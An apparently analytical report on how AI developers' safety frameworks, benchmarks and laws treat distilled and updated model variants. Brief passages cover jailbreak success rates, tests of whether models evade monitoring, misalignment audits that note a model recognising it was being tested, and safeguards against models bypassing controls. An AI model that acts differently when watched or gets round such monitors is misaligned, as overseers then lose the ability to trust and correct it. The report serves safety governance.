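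| Artificial Analysis's index | A model at one effort setting | When it has results, possibly before public release | Ranked beside the large models |
| METR's time horizons | An agent built on a model | When METR tests it; trends use record-setters | Included if they set a record |

None of these organizations designed its rules to assign legal duties. The record-setting rule is useful for tracking how fast the best AI is improving, but less useful to a regulator, because a model released a week after a slightly better one is left off the list even though it may be just as dangerous.

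### One model, several scores

A model's score on a benchmark can vary widely with the test setup, the software that connects the model to the test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and ARC Prize, which makes the test, verified the result. Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup, so which of the two models ranks first depends on the setup used.

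A standard setup treats all models alike, and outsiders can repeat it. An adapted setup comes closer to what a determined user could get out of the model, which matters more if the purpose is to find dangerous abilities. The choice of setup also affects the Anthropic scores above, because the company tested its Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. Fable 5.2's three-point lead over Astra may partly reflect that difference.

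Effort settings also complicate the ranking, because a small student can narrow the gap with a large model by reasoning for longer. Anyone who has the weights can choose how long the model reasons, so a legal test should use the highest setting that is practical. A company that reported Student's scores at a low setting would make the model look further from the frontier than it is.

### General rank and dangerous abilities

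A model's general rank can hide a change in its ability in one dangerous subject. The Chinese company Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, losing 9.5 points on one lowers the average by about a quarter of a point, which is too little to notice.

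The hacking ability Kimi K3.1 Pro kept may matter more than what it lost. Even with the material left out, it was far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model, which scored 33% on the same test. A rule based on rank among current models might class the new model as reassuringly weak at hacking, although it would count as a large step up under a rule based on a fixed level of ability.

The Biden order's main definition used dangerous abilities instead of a general rank. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that it covered large models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks and evading human control. The definition was vague because the order did not specify how well a model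 had to perform, so its reporting rules used a compute threshold until a government department could write something better.

Under a test of this kind, both Teacher and Update could qualify, Teacher for its skill in biology and Update for its skill in coding, if that made it good enough at hacking. Both would stay covered after better models appeared. The EU's rising threshold works badly here, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 can still do so in 2028, when it is no longer among the best. Developers' own frameworks mostly use fixed levels for this reason.

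### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen and does not depend on benchmarks. Under this proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not exceed a limit until they understood their models well enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

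To calculate perplexity, an evaluator runs a model over a text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose the text has four tokens and the probabilities were 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Then:

> log-perplexity = −(ln 0.5 + ln 0.25 + ln 0.8 + ln 0.1) / 4 = 4.61 / 4 = 1.15
>
> perplexity = e^1.15 = 3.2

A perplexity of 3.2 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Log-perplexity is the average of the ordinary training loss, so developers also call it pre-training loss when they measure it at the end of pre-training.

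A model's log-perplexity depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. If another model split the same text into two longer tokens and gave it the same total probability, its log-perplexity would be 4.61 / 2 = 2.30, even though it predicted the text equally well. OpenAI measures its models on its own private codebase, and its scores run from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's scores, on different data, run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. The two sets of scores can't be compared to tell which company is ahead. Regulators could fix part of this by requiring companies to test on a common text and divide the total log-loss by the text's length in characters.

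Perplexity summarizes broad ability in one number, does not hit a ceiling as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins, which gives a developer time to prepare. But it does not capture the effects of that training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and three objections to using loss as a limit. The table shows the evidence for the first objection, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index.

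| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also have the same loss, 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through.

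Evidence from other developers' models suggests that the problem is general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 reasoning models with public weights and between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Among models with equal perplexity, the Epoch AI score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. If the same held for closed models, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by half at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially since a cap would push developers to put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

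The relationship between loss and capability may also change over time. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Capability scores have not sped up nearly as much, according to 机器之心's account of the METR analysis. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to the opposite pattern in earlier years, when GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite nearly three years of progress between them.

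Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make a model's loss look worse without harming the finished product, for instance by changing how they finish pre-training. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so a bad score would not hurt sales. To get a bad capability score, a company would have to sell a worse model or lie. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

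The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would encourage developers to take smaller, cheaper base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through later training at the same time and audited them for misaligned behavior. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67, where lower is better. The differences are modest, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

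### What perplexity would show about a student

For distillation alone, perplexity is a reasonable measure. The scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues predicts a student's perplexity, which in most cases is somewhat higher for a small student than for its large teacher. Teacher would therefore have the lowest perplexity in the invented family and would reach any limit first. That might be the right result for biology, where remembering many facts helps a model both predict text and cause harm.

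Update would cause a problem if the company measured loss at the end of pre-training. It would have the same score as Student, because both came from the same pre-training run, and the score would not reflect the further training that took Update past Teacher at coding. VibeThinker-3B would probably score even worse, because a base model with 3 billion parameters predicts general text much worse than one with hundreds of billions, whatever it later learns about mathematics.

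Distillation can also bring the effects of reinforcement learning into pre-training. Suppose Teacher learned to solve hard problems through reinforcement learning before it wrote 2 trillion tokens for Student. Student then picks up some of that skill during pre-training. Its loss on ordinary human text might hardly improve, because people rarely write out solutions the way Teacher does. The loss could even get worse as Student adapts to Teacher's style, without anyone trying to cheat.

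Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would test the strongest internal models. Teacher's loss would then give the first warning in January, and Update's capability score would give a second in October if the company tested Update itself instead of reusing Student's results from May.

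## How developers' safety frameworks treat variants

Developers release variants too often to repeat months of testing for each one. Their safety frameworks therefore include rules on when a variant needs its own assessment and when the developer can rely on an earlier model's. For the invented company, such rules would determine whether it had to test Update for dangerous abilities in October or could reuse Student's results from May.

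### OpenAI's list of covered releases

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm and needs safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at Critical would create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help.

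The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risk. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release outside the company;
- any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only in-house;
- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing its weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier reports no longer fit;
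- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

This wording dates from April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says the company plans to revise the framework. But on 1 September, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level, it still linked to the 2025 version.

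A footnote narrows the entry on distilled models. If OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or quantizes a model it has already rated below High, the result "ordinarily" needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. The exemption does not cover variants of a model rated High. If the invented company followed this framework and had rated Teacher High in biology, it would have to determine whether Student was High too. If it had rated Teacher below High in every category, it could normally release Student without additional safety measures.

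The company might also have no rating for Teacher. The framework covers models in development if OpenAI forecasts that they could pose a severe risk before release, but a model used only to generate training text may not meet that condition. The company would then have no earlier finding to rely on when it assesses Student.

Because of the word "unexpectedly", the entry read alone would cover an accidental gain but not a planned one of the same size. Update's coding gain was planned, since the company gave it extra training for that purpose. The framework's general rule avoids this problem because it covers any update with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold. Still, a developer cannot know whether a gain is significant without measuring it, so using the exemption responsibly means running at least a quick test on every variant.

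Small gains can also add up. Suppose the company releases six updates, each scoring five points higher on a hacking test than the one before. No single gain looks significant, but the sixth update scores 30 points above the model that the company originally assessed. The footnote does not specify which earlier model to compare with. The sensible choice is the most recent one that had a full assessment.

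The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. Every covered model goes through automated tests, and the group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert testing. It also recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject under the oversight of a board committee. No outsider has to approve a decision that a distilled model needs no assessment. OpenAI commits to publishing results only for "major deployments", so outsiders may not learn of the decision.

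### OpenAI's second framework

Since 28 May 2026, OpenAI has had a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is the company's official framework under California's law and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

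The Preparedness Framework's coverage does not depend on compute, while the Frontier Governance Framework covers the models that meet the Californian or European legal definition. If the invented company had a framework like the latter, Student would fall outside the Californian part on the narrow reading of California's definition, but within the European part if Teacher's text stayed private.

The newer framework does not mention distillation. When OpenAI releases an updated model, the framework allows "lighter-touch" evaluations to check whether the model needs more safeguards or a revised safety report. OpenAI will revise the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe the case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, for instance because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. For its most capable frontier models, it also considers a revision every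 six months. It can skip that revision if the capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code of Practice.

OpenAI's rule on distilled models is harder to enforce because it is in the older of the company's two documents. California requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish, and OpenAI has designated the newer document as that framework. If OpenAI broke the rule, the state would first have to show that the law also makes the older document binding. It could cite OpenAI's statement that the two documents "together" set out its practices.

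Unclear wording can also make a breach hard to establish. The Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for models at High in cybersecurity before large-scale use inside the company. But it describes the danger as a model that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction. A developer could read this as requiring the safeguards for every model at High in cybersecurity, or only for those that also have long-range autonomy. The difference matters for coding variants such as GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity.

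### The Code of Practice's comparison with an assessed model

The Code of Practice allows a developer to do less for a new model if it compares well with a reference model. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, including a report to the EU's AI Office.

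The new model counts as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm;
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences;
- the developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that is likely to increase the risk.

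A developer need not bring in independent outside evaluators for a model that qualifies.

The company would have trouble using this provision for Student. Teacher is the obvious reference model, but the company has never sold it and may never have sent the AI Office a report on it. The company would have to put Teacher through the full process first. That seems right, because an untested teacher is poor evidence that its student is safe.

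For Update, the company could use Student as the reference model. Update is no better than Student in biology, so it could qualify for that risk. It probably wouldn't qualify for hacking, because its better coding is likely to raise its scores on hacking tests. The company would then have to assess hacking more fully, which is more precise than treating the whole model as either new or old.

The Code's comparison is stricter than OpenAI's footnote because it requires test scores and a check of the safeguards, although the developer still chooses which benchmarks are relevant. It is more lenient in that a developer can use it for a variant of a model at High, as long as that model's risks were acceptable with its safeguards in place.

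### Triggers based on progress and time

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment if a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last assessed model, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines training compute with gains from better methods. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment in other cases, and decided with the chief executive whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

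Update might have avoided both triggers. Its extra training added 44% to Student's compute, far less than a fourfold increase, although better training methods could have raised the effective figure. It also went on sale five months after Student. An update in December would have met the time limit however small its own improvement was, so this rule handles the accumulation of small gains better than OpenAI's footnote does. However, the rule's overall measure of progress can miss a large gain in one dangerous subject.

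The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets qualitative criteria rather than numerical thresholds for when a model needs a risk assessment. The first external release of a new frontier model needs one. A later version of the same model needs another if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Update would need one because of its coding ability. Student would need one if Google regarded it as a new model rather than a later version of Teacher, which had no external release.

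| Framework | When a variant needs a full assessment | When it can rely on earlier work | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | It has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards reports do not address | It comes from a model below High and shows no sign of a significant gain | Safety Advisory Group, then company leadership |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | The reasons for accepting the model's risks may no longer hold | Its capabilities have not materially changed, or it is similarly safe or safer | OpenAI's US and Irish companies |
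| Anthropic, 2025 version | Fourfold gain in effective compute, or six months of improvements | It is below both limits | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | New capabilities or materially better performance | The change is smaller than that | Internal governance bodies |
| EU Code of Practice | It fails the comparison with a reference model | It passes the comparison for the risk in question | The developer, which reports to the AI Office |

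In all five, the developer makes the first judgement. Only the Code has a regulator that routinely receives the reasoning.

### Models that OpenAI called "not a frontier model"

OpenAI's list begins with "every frontier model" and gives o1 and o3 as examples, but it doesn't define the term. Two releases from early 2025 show how much the definition can matter.

The first was GPT-4.5. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the model's system card, dated 27 February 2025, that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM" (large language model). The company was judging by capability. GPT-4.5 knew more and wrote better than earlier models, but scored below o1, o3-mini and the research agent deep research on most tests of dangerous ability. OpenAI had also trained it partly on data derived from smaller models, so the student was larger than its teachers.

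The label had little effect on how OpenAI tested GPT-4.5. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests throughout training and again on the finished model. Its Safety Advisory Group rated the model medium risk overall on the scale then in use, with low ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy. METR had access to an earlier checkpoint for seven days and estimated a time horizon of about 30 minutes. OpenAI published all this in the system card, as it would have for a frontier model.

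OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying that it was "not a frontier model". Critics objected that customers were getting a new model with no safety report. OpenAI later published safety evaluations for GPT-4.1 and argued that the model offered no new ways of interacting with a model and was no more intelligent than o3.

The comparison with o3 was reasonable as a claim about capability, but OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1. When GPT-4.1 launched, nobody outside the company could read the o3 assessment that supposedly made a separate one for GPT-4.1 unnecessary. GPT-4.1's lower intelligence also does not show how readily it would refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI later published evaluations that addressed this question, and it could have published them at launch.

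OpenAI released version 2 of its Preparedness Framework the day after GPT-4.1, and the system card for its o-series models describes their launch as the first under that version. It is unclear whether version 2 would have changed the outcome for GPT-4.1. It would have covered the model if the model had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, but OpenAI would still have decided whether the release was "major" enough for a public report. The state laws leave developers less room to argue that a model is not a frontier model, because any model above their compute threshold is one, whatever its developer calls it. A developer can still make that argument for a strong variant below the threshold.

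### High ratings for smaller models

OpenAI's ratings since then show how quickly dangerous abilities reach its cheaper models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding variant, as having "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" but not reaching High. The later ratings were higher:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Rating in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Thinking, a reasoning model | High, the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level |
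| 5 May | GPT-5.5 Instant, a model for quick answers | High, the first Instant model at that level |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High for all three |
| 1 September | Astra | Critical |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In the July release, Sol was the flagship, Terra a cheaper option and Luna the fastest and cheapest. Whether or not OpenAI distilled Terra and Luna from Sol, they held the position in the product line that distilled models usually hold.

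OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on 63 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve hidden text. OpenAI chose challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. Sol solved 96.7% of them. Terra scored between Sol and GPT-5.5, and Luna scored between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Luna, the cheapest model in the family, therefore outscored GPT-5.4, which was released four months earlier and was OpenAI's first general-purpose model with High safeguards. All three GPT-5.6 models passed OpenAI's threshold for High on this test.

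OpenAI tested Terra and Luna and rated them High based on their own results. A developer that exempted variants for being small would have missed this. However, OpenAI did not test them separately for everything, and its reasoning about the Critical threshold shows how a developer can rely on a stronger model's assessment.

### When a stronger model's assessment is enough

To test whether Sol had reached Critical, OpenAI had it work for days at a time on widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and gained partial control in some cases, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Terra and Luna were also below Critical, because they were smaller and did worse on simpler tests such as capture-the-flag.

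This reasoning is sound for a single threshold. If Sol cannot do something, and Luna is weaker at the relevant skills, then Luna probably cannot do it either. OpenAI did not extend the argument to the High threshold, which Sol had crossed. Sol's result there could not have shown that Luna was below High, because a model can be weaker than Sol and still reach High.

The argument also depends on the models ranking in the same order in the dangerous subject as they do overall, which is not guaranteed. VibeThinker-3B matched far larger models in mathematics but trailed them badly in science, and Update beats Teacher at coding despite being a tenth of its size. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Terra scored 84.1%, the highest of the three GPT-5.6 models and above the 80% threshold.

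Terra's lead is weak evidence that it knows more biology than Sol, because one question is worth almost two points. OpenAI also counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, to avoid underestimating the models, so a model that refused more often would score higher. The company thinks the test may have become too easy to distinguish between its models. But a developer that relies on a variant being "smaller and less capable" needs tests that can distinguish between them. Sol scored 96.7% on capture-the-flag, so that test has almost no room to measure a stronger model's advantage.

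A low score is informative only if the testers brought out what the model could do. The Preparedness Framework calls for tests at the highest settings, with the best available supporting software and on a version of the model that rarely refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model, since attackers could. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what users may achieve.

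This uncertainty also applies to any variant whose classification is based on another model's result. If someone finds a better way of using Sol that produces a complete attack, the finding that Luna is below Critical immediately loses its basis. The developer should then reassess every model whose classification was based on Sol's result, so it needs a record of those models.

Small models also have an advantage that a comparison of single attempts can hide. An attacker can afford ten attempts with Student for each one with Teacher. Suppose Teacher succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time and Student 5% of the time. If the attempts are independent and the attacker can tell which one worked, ten attempts with Student succeed with probability:

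> 1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 = 0.40

For the same money, Student, the weaker model, is twice as likely to succeed. The advantage disappears if Student cannot do a necessary step at all, because more attempts do not help. A fair comparison therefore tests both models at the same cost as well as with the same number of attempts.

**Whether the safeguards are as good.** A less capable model can be more dangerous in practice if it is easier to misuse. GPT-4.5 did worse than o1 on most of OpenAI's tests of dangerous ability, but on several safety tests it was also less reliable. The figures below, from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 card, are scores on which higher is safer:

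| Test | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Requests for risky advice, such as planning attacks | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Most effective tenth of published jailbreak techniques | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks written by human testers | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The worst gap is on the strongest published jailbreak techniques, and measuring capability would not have revealed it. Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation can weaken a student's refusals, which makes such gaps more likely.

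Developers also add safeguards outside the model, and these can differ between variants. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI described new classifiers that monitor the internal activity of Sol and Terra and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. It did not list Luna among the models with this protection. OpenAI says it adapts its safeguards to each model's abilities while keeping the risk low enough in every case. This can be a sensible use of resources, but once the safeguards differ, Sol's safety tests no longer cover Luna, and OpenAI has to show that the lighter protection is enough for Luna's abilities.

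A safety assessment can become out of date without any change to the model's weights if the developer changes who can use the model or how they can use it. This is why OpenAI's list of covered releases includes changes in deployment. The cheaper models in a family usually reach the most people. A company might limit its strongest model to vetted customers and give a weaker one to everybody, or even publish the weaker model's weights, which lets anyone remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Connecting a model to new tools can also make an assessment out of date. On 29 September 2026, for example, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on that model.

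Retesting a variant need not take long if most of the tests are automated. When OpenAI updated Sol and Luna for ChatGPT a month after their release, it reran its capability tests, gave both models the same ratings as before and kept the same safeguards. It tested dangerous abilities at the highest reasoning effort, to find their upper limit, and everyday safety at the lowest, because most people use the models that way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users. A company that relied on the unchanged High rating would have had no reason to look for that problem.

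OpenAI has since begun monitoring all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tool use for models "of Sol capability or higher". This rule requires no comparison with a parent model, so it covers teachers, students and updates alike, whether or not the company plans to sell them. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it watches, which helps explain why the rule has a capability threshold. But the threshold excludes models like Terra and Luna, which are less capable than Sol but still High in cybersecurity. A developer also has to measure a model's capability during training to know when the rule begins to apply.

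## What one model name covers

OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in August 2026 without changing their names. Anyone who then looked up "Sol" in the July system card was reading about an earlier version. Anthropic, by contrast, sells one set of weights under two names. Customers choose models by name and developers publish safety reports by name, so it can be hard to tell which model a report describes and whether a new report is due.

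### How developers name and update models

A snapshot is one fixed set of weights. It is easiest to identify when its name includes a date, as in OpenAI's gpt-5-instant-aug15. An alias is a name that the developer can later point at a different snapshot, so customers who use the alias get the new model without changing their software.

Google's developer documentation sorts Gemini model names into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A stable name such as gemini-3.5-flash points to one specific model, and stable models "usually don't change". A preview name may include a month, as in gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025. Customers can build finished products on a preview model and typically pay for it, but Google may withdraw it with two weeks' notice. A "latest" name is an alias for the newest release of a variant, even an experimental one, and Google emails customers two weeks before switching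 it. Google Cloud's *Model versions* describes an alias that moves only from one stable version to the next.

In 2025 OpenAI offered developers dated snapshots of GPT-4o and an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest, for whichever version ChatGPT was using. The name developers use for Claude Fable 5, claude-fable-5, has no date, so the name alone does not show whether the weights are fixed.

Developers also retire models, after which requests for them through Google Cloud typically return an error. Outside evaluators can then no longer repeat an old test, or check whether a model involved in an accident behaved as its report describes. But retirement only ends the service, so a thief can still steal the weights if the developer keeps them.

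Many names also indicate a size or price tier. OpenAI has used "mini" and "nano", and Google "Flash" and "Flash-Lite". Newer names are harder to interpret. Google named its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements, but Carbon, the sixth element, is stronger than Argon, the eighteenth.

The same model can run at different reasoning settings, which its name may not show. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Google's cheapest Gemini 4 model, to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. It used 5,311 output tokens at the "high" setting and 31,477 at "xhigh", where its drawing was competitive with one from the more expensive Gemini 4 Neon. One drawing is weak evidence about ability, but a sixfold difference in computing is large for a single model name. OpenAI, by contrast, gave a separate name, gpt-5-thinking-pro, to gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses extra computing in parallel.

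### GPT-5, one name for several models

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models and a router that picks a model for each message. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) matches each model with a predecessor. The table's last column gives results without web access on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Label | Predecessor | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | 46% |
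| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | 55% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | 22% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | 11% |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | |

The best result is five times the worst. Refusals also varied. In a test that combined known jailbreaks with requests about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 0.5%, so the risk to a ChatGPT user depended partly on the router. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models, so the mix of models behind the name could change even if the models themselves stayed the same. Mini versions took over when a user reached a usage limit.

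The card mainly covers gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, with evaluations of the other models in an appendix. OpenAI did not rerun its safety tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro because it considered the gpt-5-thinking results strong proxies. That is reasonable for refusals, since the two models share the same weights, but it would be riskier for dangerous abilities, because several parallel attempts can find a solution that one attempt misses.

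Three months later OpenAI released two successors, described in the short *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). The addendum reports new results for refusals, jailbreaks and images. For dangerous abilities it refers readers to the GPT-5 card, and OpenAI continued to treat the models as High in biology and chemistry. But OpenAI tested near-final checkpoints for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and concluded that neither model had a plausible chance of reaching High in those areas. A reader who wants the full case for GPT-5.1's safety therefore needs both documents, even though the GPT-5 card describes different weights.

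### Fable and Mythos, two names for one model

In June 2026, Anthropic launched one underlying model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards, while Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards left in place. It kept the two names in November for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which also share one underlying model.

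Fable 5 does not answer every request sent to it. Separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic tells users when a switch happens and says it happens in under 5% of sessions on average. But most biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 4.8, so a customer who tests Fable 5 on biology is mostly testing Opus 4.8.

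Whether a test result applies to both Fable and Mythos depends on what the test measures. Anthropic ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable's level of misaligned behaviour would be similar. The inference is sound because these tendencies come mainly from the weights. The two products' hacking abilities, however, differ greatly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 has the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world, but Fable 5 made no progress on its tests of offensive tasks.

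Anthropic ran those hacking tests with Fable set to block flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus. The result shows that the classifiers caught the requests, but not how much help a customer would get from the product on sale, where Opus answers them. Artificial Analysis includes the fallback in the label "Claude Fable 5.1 (max with fallback)" on a cost chart that Willison reproduces. That label covers two models working together at one reasoning setting.

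The fallback also makes it harder to tell which model a student was distilled from. If a rival tries to distill Fable 5 and the classifiers detect it, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The rival's student would then be trained partly on Opus's outputs, even if the rival had sent every request to claude-fable-5 and recorded Fable as the only teacher.

### Gemini 4 and its missing model cards

Google released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. It gave Argon to approved cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 and released it more widely on 13 October, when Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it "our latest frontier model" in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Fifteen days later Google announced Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) called "our strongest model" in *Gemini 4 Carbon*. Carbon also went first to selected cybersecurity defenders, and it became generally available on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon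 is now available*). Hydrogen followed on 12 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*) and Neon on 18 November.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and has chapters on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of its shorter reports, also had an entry for Argon but none for the other three.

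| Model | Wider release | Score on Artificial Analysis's index | In Google's card index on 23 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October | 50 | Yes |
| Carbon | 10 November | 59 at its announcement, later 60 | No |
| Hydrogen | 12 November | 54 | No |
| Neon | 18 November | 61 | No |

A customer who consulted the index in late November would have found a card for only the lowest-scoring of the four models. Willison noticed that Google had left that model out of the line-up slide it published with Neon. A missing entry does not prove that Google broke a rule or skipped its tests. Google may have published a report elsewhere, and whether Carbon's training compute exceeds California's threshold is not public.

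If Google made Carbon by training Argon further, some of the Argon report might still apply to Carbon. But Google released no technical report or parameter count when it announced Carbon, according to *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026). Google has said that Argon responds faster than Carbon and uses fewer tokens per turn, but this does not show how the two are related. One could be derived from the other, both could be distilled from a common teacher, or they could come from separate training runs. Even if they are closely related, Argon's test scores would not be valid for Carbon, which scored nine points higher on the index.

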